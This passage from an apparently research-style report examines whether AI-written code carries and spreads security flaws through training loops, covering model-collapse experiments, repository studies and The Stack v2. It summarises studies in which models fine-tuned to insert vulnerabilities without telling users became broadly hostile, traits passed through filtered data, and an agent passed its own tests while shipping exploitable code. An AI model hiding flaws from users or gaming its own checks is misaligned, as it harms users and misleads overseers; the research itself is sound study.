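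The same pattern appeared when programs had to verify a digital signature. Go programs failed the security test 73% of the time and Python programs 4%, because the Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted method. A safer default in a popular library could therefore lower the error rate of every model that uses it without retraining, though it would not fix programs that bypass the library.

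### Degradation within one session

Code can also get worse while a model works on it, without any new training. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had a model revise programs repeatedly under four kinds of instruction. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. Each round started from the previous round's code, so a flaw introduced early could persist.

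This differs from inheritance because a new session given clean code starts without the earlier damage. The damage enters the training loop only if somebody publishes the revised code. In that case, repeated revision raises the effective error rate. If each revision has a 1% chance of adding the pasted query and nothing removes it, about 9.6% of programs will contain it after ten revisions.

More work on a program may not make it more secure, though it does not necessarily make it less secure either. In Wu and colleagues' tests, three models took about twice as many steps as Claude Fable 5 and produced less secure code. In one case, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports settings from uploaded archives. It wrote its own tests, found and fixed a silent failure caused by damaged archives, and passed all 33 of its checks, but none of its tests included a malicious archive. It had used an unsafe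 YAML loader, and all four hidden attacks succeeded.

### Effects beyond the copied flaw

Training on insecure code can also change a model's behaviour outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant inserted vulnerabilities without telling the user. The model then wrote vulnerable code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. When it was asked a selected set of ordinary questions, about 20% of its sampled replies were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such replies to those questions.

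Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as the code. Later studies reproduced the effect with other harmful material. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported it after training on bad medical advice, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect.

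Ordinary training data is very different from the data in the original experiment, where every example was insecure and the assistant concealed it. Only about 1% of the functions in Improta and colleagues' training set had a security issue that Semgrep could detect, and most of these issues were presumably accidents. The experiment shows that a concentrated set of insecure examples can have wide effects, but it gives little reason to expect that a few pasted queries in a large corpus would make a model hostile.

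A trait can pass through data that does not visibly contain it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained another copy of the original model on them. That copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, they trained a model on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and some of its misalignment also passed through filtered numbers.

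A gate that inspects each example has a selection strength close to zero against such a trait, because no single example looks wrong. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting parameters, so it is a greater concern for a laboratory that trains related models on one another's output than for unrelated models that share code through GitHub. It is unknown whether a habit such as pasting user input into queries can spread in the same way, because the experiments measured preferences and harmful answers.

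## Experiments that retrain code models on their own code

Fine-tuning a model once on flawed code shows what it inherits in a single step. Testing whether defects accumulate requires several rounds in which each new model writes the next training set. Song and colleagues ran such rounds with four code models and several kinds of gate. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop for ten generations in *Chasing Shadows*, a study of common mistakes in security research.

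### Four models, five rounds

Song and colleagues started from SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion), StarCoder2 (3 billion) and Code Llama (7 billion). In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, and the team used a gate to choose 5,000 of them and fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. The retrained model then wrote the next round's programs, which replaced the previous round's. Theory predicts the most damage when programs are replaced this way.

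The team compared no gate with two external gates and two self-gates. One external gate accepted every program that Python could compile. The other required at least 50 tokens and little repetition. For the self-gates, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept a quarter of them. The perplexity gate kept the programs that were most predictable to the model. The self-scoring gate prompted the model to judge each program and kept those for which it gave "good" the highest probability relative to "bad".

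The main benchmark was HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, each with a description and many hidden tests. The score, pass@1, is the chance that a single program from the model passes every test for its problem, averaged over the problems. A second benchmark, MBPP+, has 378 simpler problems. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-Coder's pass@1 on HumanEval+ had fallen from 0.372 to 0.043 with no gate, to 0.098 with the compile gate and to 0.122 with self-scoring.

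The next table converts the scores into problems solved after five rounds.

| Model and test | At the start | No gate | Compile | Length and repetition | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 28 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 45 | 17 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 61 | 7 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 47 | 22 | 28 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
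| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 111 | 7 | 13 | 26 | 12 | 22 |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 186 | 65 | 28 | 37 | 43 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 220 | 31 | 48 | 37 | 38 | 27 |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 147 | 81 | 34 | 50 | 66 | 56 |

The study's firmest result is that every model got much worse under every regime. The table gives little support to Song and colleagues' other conclusion, that stable retraining needs external checks instead of a model's review of its own code. Self-scoring gave the best result on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no gate than with any of the four gates. Of the 32 gated results, 16 are better than the ungated result for the same model and test, 15 are worse and one is equal.

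### How much the rankings mean

Self-scoring's lead on those three models is only three or four problems. Song and colleagues state that they drew 200 programs per problem, but the published scores correspond to whole numbers of problems, as they would with a single attempt at each. With one attempt per problem, a score of 17 could easily change by a few problems on a second try. They also trained each model only once under each regime, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

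The ranking of the gates also changed from round to round. After four rounds, ungated Qwen2.5-Coder still solved 21 HumanEval+ problems, compared with 22 with the compile gate and 14 with self-scoring. The ungated model fell to 7 in the fifth round. Of the five SantaCoder runs, the self-scoring run solved the fewest problems after round four, with 10, and the most after round five, with 17.

Another experiment by Song and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They reversed some of an external gate's decisions at random. After five rounds, the model kept 23% of its starting HumanEval score with an accurate gate, 4% when the gate erred 5% of the time, 18% at 10% and 26% at 20%. These differences probably come mostly from chance, since a gate that errs a fifth of the time is unlikely to work better than one that never errs. The team instead takes them as a sign that retraining is sensitive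 to the gate's calibration.

The MBPP+ results for StarCoder2 and Code Llama are harder to dismiss, because in both models the ungated run solved more problems than the compile-gated run after each of the five rounds, finishing 37 and 47 problems ahead. Song and colleagues comment only that valid syntax does not guarantee a correct program. That explains why a compile gate might fail to help, but not why it would do harm.

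### A gate that rejects one program in ten

The compile gate seems to do much better when only the programs it accepted are counted, but the programs counted as executable include those that stop because a library is not installed. For Qwen2.5-Coder after five rounds, 89.8% of accepted programs counted as executable, compared with 33.4% with no gate. In a check of 500 programs from the tenth round of compile-gated training, only 11.4% ran without any error, while 78% stopped at a missing library. A program that stops there has not yet run most of its code, so nobody knows whether the rest works.

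The gate was also weak against wrong programs in general. The team needed 5,568 candidates to get 5,000 that compiled, so the gate rejected about 10%. By then Qwen2.5-Coder was failing about 90% of HumanEval problems. If it failed as often on the training prompts, the gate's selection strength against wrong programs was about 0.11. It was 1 against syntax errors and 0 against most other mistakes, including the pasted query, which compiles.

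Without a gate, Qwen2.5-Coder lost on average about 35% of its remaining correct answers in each round. In the simple recursion, clean code disappears when the error rate exceeds the selection strength, and an error rate of 0.35 is far above a selection strength of 0.11. But the recursion tracks only one defect, and a benchmark score reflects many. A model may keep solving an easy problem almost every time long after it has stopped solving harder ones, so its total score can level off above zero even where most correct answers are disappearing.

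### The self-gate theorem

Song and colleagues' case against self-gates rests on a proof as well as on the experiment. Let p be the probability that the model writes a certain program for a prompt, and r the probability that the gate accepts it. The program's share of the next training set is then:

```
share = p × r / (sum of p × r over all programs)

if r = k for every program the model writes:
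share = p × k / k = p
```

A self-gate that gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write therefore has the same effect as no gate, whatever the value of k. A model that approves all its programs and one that approves a random tenth of them both train on an unfiltered sample of their own output. Suppose a model pastes user input into 30% of its queries and gives those queries the same score as the rest. However many programs it rejects, 30% of the accepted queries will still contain pasted input.

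Song and colleagues also derive a condition for a safe self-gate. If its acceptance probability for every program is within e of a good external gate's, and the external gate accepts at least a share z of the model's output, the two gates' training distributions differ by at most 2e/z, summed over all programs. If e is 1 percentage point and z is 50%, at most 2% of one training set has to change to match the other. If the external gate accepts only 2% of the output, the same 1-point difference could change up to half the training set. A self-gate therefore needs to be most accurate when the model is already writing mostly bad code.

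Real self-gates may not reach the state that the theorem describes. Song and colleagues report that the self-scoring gate became a rubber stamp, with the model's scores for its own programs rising while its correctness fell. They do not tabulate those scores, and the gate could not have approved everything because it always kept exactly the top quarter. Its ranking could, however, have stopped reflecting quality. Consistent with this, after five rounds 32.0% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder's self-gate kept were executable by the lenient count, slightly less than with no gate. But there is no matching figure for the first round, so the gate may never have been able to recognize executable programs.

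The benchmark scores do not closely fit the rubber-stamp explanation either. Song and colleagues say SantaCoder's self-scoring run reached a high score on MBPP, the version of MBPP+ with fewer tests, and then dropped sharply. But in their round-by-round results, the run scored 7.7% after one round, the lowest of the five regimes, and 7.9% after five. On HumanEval+, it solved 18, 13, 12, 10 and then 17 problems over the five rounds.

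Song and colleagues cite a rising pass rate in support of the perplexity gate. The rate rose from 17% to 24% for SantaCoder and from 18% to 24% for Qwen2.5-Coder, but hardly changed for StarCoder2. Even at the end, the gate rejected three quarters of the programs. Its more obvious weakness is that it favours programs to which the model already assigns high probability, so it sharpens the output distribution much as a low temperature does.

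### Most of the loss comes early

Three of the four ungated models suffered more than half of their total loss on HumanEval+ in the first round. If errors built up slowly, as harmful mutations do, the scores should decline at a fairly steady rate. SantaCoder solved 28 problems at the start, 15 after the first round, and 15, 12, 11 and 12 after the next four. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 23.8% to 3.3% in one round and to zero by the fifth.

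Compile-gated Qwen2.5-Coder solved 220 MBPP+ problems at the start. This fell to 17 after one round and 10 after two, but had risen to 48 after five.

Random sampling, or drift, is too weak to cause such losses. With 5,000 programs per round, it should remove about 0.1% of a model's variety over five rounds. Even if only 50 of those programs involve a particular coding decision, the loss of variety in that decision would be about 10%.

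The training procedure is a more likely cause. Unless each of the 3,000 steps used a single program, the model trained on the same 5,000 programs more than once. The training loss in most runs was below 0.06, so the model typically gave at least 94% probability to the next token of its own earlier output. Sumit and colleagues found that training on each answer twice makes a model's output much less varied. Training on a few thousand narrow examples can also make a small model forget skills those examples don't use. Fine-tuning the same models in the same way on 5,000 human-written programs would show how much of the damage comes from the procedure, but Song and colleagues do not report such a run.

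The team also tested adding a small amount of fresh code. In each round, 250 new programs from a verified outside source replaced 5% of the training set, and the rest had passed an execution check. The model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% with the check alone and 36% with neither. The drop from 25% to 18% may be chance, since these were single runs. The fresh code's failure to stop the decline is less surprising, because at a 5% share, about 77% of the material after five rounds (0.95^5) still descends from model output through every round. The outside code has therefore had little time to have an effect, and the experiment is weak evidence about a public pool in which people still write a large share of the code.

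In the longest run, SantaCoder retrained for 20 rounds with the length-and-repetition gate. Song and colleagues found this run more stable than the self-gated runs, but those lasted at most ten rounds, and all of the runs ended below the starting score. Song and colleagues suggest that different models approach the same low level of performance. Several HumanEval+ curves do flatten, but the scores are noisy, and a plateau after five to ten rounds may not last. MBPP+ scores fell further in most runs.

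### Ten generations of rising perplexity

Evertz and colleagues measured perplexity instead of correctness. As the model trained on its own code over ten generations, its perplexity rose and varied more, so the later models were worse at prediction and less consistent. The original model may have seen the experiment's code in pretraining, which would have made its initial perplexity unusually low and the later rise look steeper than on unfamiliar code.

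The experiment shows that the familiar decline in language models also occurs when the text is code, but it doesn't show whether the programs became more defective. Perplexity depends on how probable each token is, and a defect can be highly probable. For example, a model that has learned to paste user input into every query will assign a high probability to that code and a low probability to a parameterized query. Perplexity may also rise because a model has forgotten a project's naming style, even if the number of bugs hasn't changed.

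The same study suggests that researchers rarely think about the problem. Evertz and colleagues examined 72 security papers that relied on language models, from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. In ten of them, researchers clearly trained a model on another model's output, and none of those ten papers discussed model collapse.

### What a closer test would need

Neither experiment measured security, so we can't tell from them how the load of a defect like the pasted query would change. Song and colleagues used tests that did not check whether an attacker could exploit a program. They had no gate that required a program to pass a complete set of tests for its task, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters. Apart from the 5% trial, no human code entered the loop. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) finds that collapse typically appears within a few generations when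 each round gets too little fresh real data, and both experiments fit that pattern. Public training data is different because old human code stays available and new human code keeps arriving.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a newer design that is closer to how laboratories work. Training starts from a verified set, such as human data. Each round adds examples aimed at the current model's weaknesses, with answers from a strong, verified source, and keeps all the earlier ones. It then fine-tunes the same original model on everything collected so far, so damage from repeated fine-tuning does not carry over and any remaining decline must come from the data. The design is for general instruction-following models, and it measures collapse by performance on held-out tasks, which would not reveal a stable or rising load of one security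 flaw.

No published experiment appears to combine such a design with a count of vulnerabilities. Researchers could start with a clean code corpus, put the pasted query into 5% of the relevant programs, vary the share of human code, and attack each new model's programs with a malicious search term. A thousand programs per model would be enough to distinguish the starting load of 5% from the 9.5% that the recursion gave after three generations with 90% model-written code. Distinguishing 9.5% from the 10.5% expected with 99% model-written code would take about 7,000 programs per model and several training runs.

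### The record of the largest models

Small models collapsed in these experiments, but large commercial models kept improving even as model-written code spread through the repositories they learn from. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict unseen code after pretraining. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI models, the results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase.

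The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model (overfeed.news 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*). The typical probability of the actual next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

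In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and colleagues calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anthropic's chief science officer published a curve in response that also shows a decline for Anthropic's models (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

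A delay in scaling up pretraining would explain the flat stretch before 2026 more simply than contaminated data would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although almost three years separate them. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the jump in 2026 reflects the delayed scale-up together with two years of ordinary research. If model-written code had been holding the models back, progress probably would not have sped up once there was more of it.

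Mowshowitz cautions that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. OpenAI's models may also have written some of the test code. Later models might then predict it well partly because it resembles their own output, and the score would improve because of the loop.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything done to a model after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR report that finished models are quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, and that these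 skills are becoming harder to measure.

This record is strong evidence that the collapse in Song and colleagues' experiment is not happening to the largest models. Developers of those models mix in human data, filter it, test code by running it and usually start pretraining from scratch. The small-model loop in the experiment did none of these in full. But the record does not show how fast the largest models would have improved with cleaner data, because no laboratory has published a matching model trained without any model-written code.

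A model's low loss on code also does not show that the code it writes is safe. Suppose 30% of the database queries in the test code are pasted, and a single token decides between the two versions. A model that gives the pasted version a probability of 30% has an average loss of 0.61 on that token. A safer model that gives it only 1% has a higher loss, 1.39, because it is penalized heavily whenever the pasted version appears. In a program of 500 tokens, the difference is less than 0.002 per token, too small to notice next to an improvement of 0.15. A rise in the load of one vulnerability could also go unnoticed while the overall loss kept falling.

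The security tests of current coding agents are consistent with this, since most of the working programs in Wu and colleagues' study were insecure. General ability and the load of a particular defect can evidently change independently. Only direct counts of that defect, in repositories and in model-written code, can show whether its load is rising or falling.

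## Defects in public repositories and training datasets

Model-written code doesn't have to be labeled, so researchers must estimate its share of public code from traces that coding tools leave behind. Their estimates vary widely, partly because the researchers count different things.

### How much new public code models write

The highest recent figure comes from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March. People may have rewritten some of these drafts, and the figure does not separate public projects, which laboratories can crawl, from private ones.

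Counts of commits give lower figures. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project, and a pull request usually contains several. Khosravani and Mockus (*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for agents' accounts, phrases that agents add to commit messages, tool names attached to a programmer's name, and agents' configuration files. In projects with at least one agent commit, agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

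The two sources give different figures for March 2026, 17% and 6.7%. Missing labels probably explain part of the gap. Many projects squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's name. OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in one dataset, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its name. Anthropic's Claude Code had the reverse pattern, with 850,157 commits and 5,137 pull requests. Searching only for Claude Code's own account would have found 28,154 of those commits, or about one in thirty.

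| What the estimate counts | Share | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that began as an agent's draft (EconoTimes) | over 40% | September 2026 | Includes private projects and drafts that people rewrote |
| Commits with an agent's traces, in projects that have any (Khosravani and Mockus) | 6.7% | March 2026 | Misses unlabelled commits and leaves out projects without agents |
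| Projects with any trace of an agent (*Agentic Much?* (2026)) | 22 to 29% | February 2026 | A single trace is enough |

Agents' share of commits also understates their share of code, because agents tend to make larger changes. In a small sample, Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. If that ratio held everywhere, agents making 6.7% of commits would write about 12% of new lines.

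GitHub's total volume suggests that agents make a much higher share of commits. Monthly commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. If people were still committing at the previous year's pace, agents would account for five sixths of the total. This estimate is rough because automatic backups and people working faster may explain part of the growth.

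In the simple recursion, this uncertainty about the share of model-written code makes only a modest difference unless the share is very high. With an error rate of 2%, a load of 5% in human code and no gate, the pool would settle at a load of 5.1% if models wrote 6.7% of it, and at 6.3% if they wrote 40%. If the true share were five sixths, the load would be a more worrying 13.6%.

Today's models also learned mostly from code that predates the surge in agent-written code. Training data for Qwen3-Coder-Next ended in September 2025. In mid-October 2025, only 15 to 19% of projects showed any trace of an agent, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Some earlier code was also model-written, because programmers had been pasting in unlabeled chatbot answers since late 2022. But if the agent-written code of 2026 affects what models write,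 the effect will appear mainly in models not yet trained.

### What agents' commits add and remove

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 commits labeled with one of five AI coding tools. The commits came from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. The team ran three code checkers on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files in each commit, before and after the change. They counted a new warning on a changed line as an introduced issue and a warning that disappeared as a fixed one.

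The commits introduced 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were bugs and 4.7% were security issues. The 9.1% of commits that introduced issues averaged 17.5 each. Two researchers checked a sample of the warnings by hand and judged that about 86% pointed to real problems.

One of the security issues closely resembles the pasted query. In Data Formulator, a Microsoft project, GitHub Copilot wrote a function that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into an SQL command. The flaw remained for several weeks until the maintainer rewrote the code. To prevent this flaw, the program has to check the name against a list of permitted tables. A parameterized query alone would not have been enough, because databases generally accept a search term as a parameter but not a table name.

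The same agent commits fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a small net improvement. But they introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed.

The defect load may have fallen even where the ratio is above 1, because the commits also added clean code. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, 50 of them with a security flaw. Agents add 200 functions, six of them flawed, and repair four of the original 50. They have introduced 1.5 flaws for each repair, but the load has fallen from 5% to 4.3%.

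The ratio also can't show that agents are worse than people, because Liu and colleagues have no human comparison group. They left one out because commits without an AI label may still contain AI-written code. Earlier research they cite found that people's projects also accumulate problems mainly when programmers add new code.

The team then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project and found 22.7% of them still there. If programmers removed issues at a steady rate, fewer of the older ones would remain. The results show no such decline:

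| Age of the issue | Still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The four groups in the table come from different commits, and often from different projects, so the table does not follow one set of issues as it ages. It is consistent with issues either disappearing within weeks or staying for a long time, but does not confirm that pattern.

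A missing issue was not necessarily fixed, because an issue also counts as gone if the project deleted the file. The team also searched every branch of each project, including branches that may never have been merged into the main version, so some issues may have disappeared because the project dropped the whole change.

The hand-checked sample suggests that typical issues last longer than the overall figure implies. From the published accuracy rates, we calculate that 48 of the 99 sampled issues still existed, about twice the overall rate. The researchers drew them from commits they had already verified, which may have given small commits more weight. A few huge commits whose issues all disappeared together could then explain the low overall figure.

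Liu and colleagues also report that the number of surviving issues grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. AI-labelled commits multiplied over the same period, so we can infer little about the load from this growth.

### A comparison with people in the same projects

Khosravani and Mockus compared agents with people, using signs of trouble that appear later in a project's history. One sign is a revert, in which a project undoes a commit. Projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. In the OpenHands comparison, they reverted 1.4% of the agent's commits and 1.0% of human ones.

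Khosravani and Mockus also took files in which a person had fixed a bug and checked who had made the previous change to each file. If agents caused bugs as often as people did, their share of those previous changes should match their share of all commits in the project. Claude Code's share of the previous changes was only a third of its share of all commits, and for Aider, another coding agent, the figure was just over half. They take this as evidence that agents do not introduce more defects than people.

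The evidence is weaker than these ratios suggest, because the measure includes only bugs that people fixed. More than half of Claude Code's commit messages mentioned fixing something. If agents now repair many of their own bugs, those bugs aren't counted. Unlabelled agent commits also count as human, which makes the comparison less accurate. Still, the results don't support the idea that agents' commits are much buggier than the human commits around them. They provide little evidence about security flaws, which can remain in a file for years before anyone notices and fixes them.

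### Vulnerabilities that researchers have traced to AI

In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot", and collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. They excluded 586 files in which the phrase was not in a comment, often because it was part of an import statement. CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, found at least one catalogued weakness in 861 (12.1%) of the remaining 7,117 files.

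The rate was 16 to 19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript and 2.5 to 7% for TypeScript. It varied more by language than by tool. Of the weaknesses in the files, SQL injection had the highest average severity, at 8.8 out of 10 across published vulnerabilities of that type.

These files are an unusual sample because more than 90% of them credited ChatGPT, and programmers who credit a chatbot in a comment may be students or beginners more often than others. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the median distance from the comment to the first weakness was 43 lines, so people may have written some of the flawed code. They also did not scan comparable human-written files. The 12.1% figure covers labelled code from roughly the first year of ChatGPT, and only a repeat with the same scanner and search terms would show whether the defect load has changed since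 then.

*Vibe Security Radar*, a public database from Georgia Tech's SSLab security laboratory, starts from published vulnerability advisories. For each one, it looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, traces the repaired lines to the commit that introduced them, and checks that commit for the signature of an AI tool. It then uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

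The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives a total of about 18 for the last seven months of 2025. The database's latest total is 78, covering May 2025 to 24 March 2026.

The true number must be higher, because the method misses private code, code from tools that leave no signature, code whose signature programmers have removed, and flaws that nobody has published or fixed. Hanqing Zhao, who leads the project, estimates in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the true number is 5 to 10 times the detected one, which would mean roughly 400 to 800 cases.

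Zhao also warns against reading the low count as proof that AI writes safer code. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits, so if AI had caused only 74 of about 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would have to be far safer than human code, which Zhao doesn't find credible. Detection gaps explain only part of the low count. The method could trace only the 24% of advisories that come with a fix, and the 78 cases are 0.7% of those. Many vulnerabilities published today are also in code written before coding agents existed. A fair test would compare vulnerabilities in agent-written and human-written code of the same age.

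The rise from 6 to 35 is equally hard to interpret, because agents were writing several times as much code by March as they had a few months earlier. Half of the ten most recent database entries also concern one product, the AI assistant OpenClaw, so a burst of attention to one popular program can change the monthly count considerably.

### Recognising AI code from its text

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that guesses from a file's text whether a model wrote it, to avoid relying on authorship labels. They applied it to changes in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories from 2022 to mid-2025, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

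According to the paper's abstract, nearly identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects because programmers use the same models, and AI-introduced defects last longer and spread to more files when reviewers look at the code only superficially. Both claims are plausible and directly relevant to the loop of training on model-written code. But they remain hypotheses, because the results include no count of recurring templates and no measure of how closely anyone reviewed a change.

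The detector itself is a bigger problem. In a test on equal numbers of human and AI files, it caught 72.2% of the AI files, and 71.6% of the files it flagged were really AI-written. For every 1,000 AI files in such a test, it therefore flags 722 correctly and about 286 human files by mistake. On real projects, we should expect:

```
share flagged = 0.722 × (AI share) + 0.286 × (human share)
```

The detector would flag about 29% of files even if people had written all of them. Wang and colleagues report that AI wrote 25% of Java files, 27% of C files, about 33% of JavaScript files and 45% of TypeScript files. By this formula, the Java and C results are consistent with no AI-written files. The JavaScript result corresponds to a true share of about 10%, and the TypeScript result to about 39%.

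Even the corrected figures are doubtful, because they assume that the detector makes the same errors on recent projects as it did in the test. The human files in the test dated from 2008 to 2010, and programmers' style has changed since then. The detector also labels 60 to 68% of contributions throughout 2022 as AI-written, although ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. It is probably misclassifying modern human code as AI-written.

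The same errors affect the security results. For instance, 87% of the vulnerabilities in code flagged as AI-written were open to attack over a network, compared with 81% of those in other code. This difference may be real, or it may arise because the detector flags more files in languages common in web development, where most vulnerabilities are open to network attack whoever wrote the code.

### Flaws that spread by copying

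Unrelated projects can share a flaw even when no model wrote the code, because programmers copy code. When the original project fixes a vulnerability, the copies usually stay unpatched. In a 2022 study that Jahanshahi and Mockus build on, Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus named these unpatched copies orphan vulnerabilities. They traced a few known vulnerabilities through nearly all public code and found many unpatched copies, some in active projects with more than 1,000 stars. They sent patches to a number of maintainers, but only a small percentage applied them.

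Programmers also copy code from question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow. In 2017, Fischer and colleagues examined 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. Nearly all of the apps with such code contained at least one insecure snippet. An insecure answer can enter a training corpus from the original web page and from each project that used it.

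The best-documented case of a flaw that spread from project to project, and then into models, is a form of path traversal. Suppose the shop's website keeps product pictures in one folder and adds the requested file name to the folder's path:

```
file = path.join("/shop/images", requested)
```

A request for `lamp.jpg` returns a picture of a lamp. In file paths, `..` means "go up one folder", so a request for `../../etc/passwd` leaves the picture folder and returns a system file that lists the server's accounts. A safe program checks that the final path is still inside the picture folder.

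In *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for one common version of this mistake. They found 1,756 vulnerable projects, confirming each case by attacking a copy of the program. Maintainers fixed 14% of the cases the researchers reported. Several popular language models had also learned the pattern and wrote it in their answers.

Agents' commits now contain many instances of the same type of mistake. Liu and colleagues counted 8,677 scanner warnings for path traversal in the commits they studied, more than a third of the security issues they found. Many of the flagged paths may never receive untrusted input. Nobody has followed one flawed line of code from a human project into a model and out into an agent's commit, but the two studies together show the same kind of mistake at each of those points.

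Removing duplicates from a training set works much better against flaws that people copied than against flaws that a model repeats. If 1,000 programmers paste the same flawed file into their projects, a laboratory that removes duplicates will keep one copy. But if a model writes the same flaw into the code for 1,000 different shops, the variable names and surrounding code will differ, so most of the files will stay. Removing duplicates may therefore give the model's habits more weight in the next corpus.

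### Known bugs in The Stack v2

Jahanshahi and Mockus measured how many flaws with published fixes are in a real training set, The Stack v2. They calculated a fingerprint of each file in the dataset and looked it up in World of Code, a research archive of nearly all public projects. If any project had ever replaced that exact file with a newer version, they searched the commit message for words such as "fix", "bug" or a CVE number. Because the search covers all projects, it can use a fix in one project to find an orphan copy left unfixed in another.

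The full dataset has 583 million files. Its makers also offer a cleaned set of 87 million files, with near-duplicates removed and further filters applied. The cleaned set contains fewer known bugs:

| | Full set | Cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Of those, files that a fix updated | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Files with a known fix, as a share of all files | about 3.0% | about 1.5% |

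Cleaning appears to halve the share of files with a known fix, but the table is not a reliable before-and-after test because it compares two collections that only partly overlap. Only 26% of the files in the cleaned set also appeared in the full list that the researchers used, although all of them should have.

In the cleaned set, 19,944 files, or about one in 4,400, had a later version whose commit message named a CVE. That share is small, but the experiments that Gilestro cites suggest that a model can learn a rare behaviour from about 250 planted documents. The commit messages named 6,947 different CVEs, however, so most individual flaws probably appear only a few times.

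The count may include files that were never vulnerable, because a commit that fixes a CVE may also change other files, such as a test or a list of versions. It also misses some vulnerabilities, because many programmers fix them without mentioning the CVE number and many flaws never receive one. The researchers read 20 of the commits they had classed as bug fixes and found three that were not clearly fixes.

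The records of where files came from are also unreliable. About 11% of the files in the cleaned set existed in more than one project. For 62% of those, the project named in the dataset was not the one where the file first appeared. A laboratory that watched only the named project for security fixes would miss many of them.

### How different filters treat a flawed file

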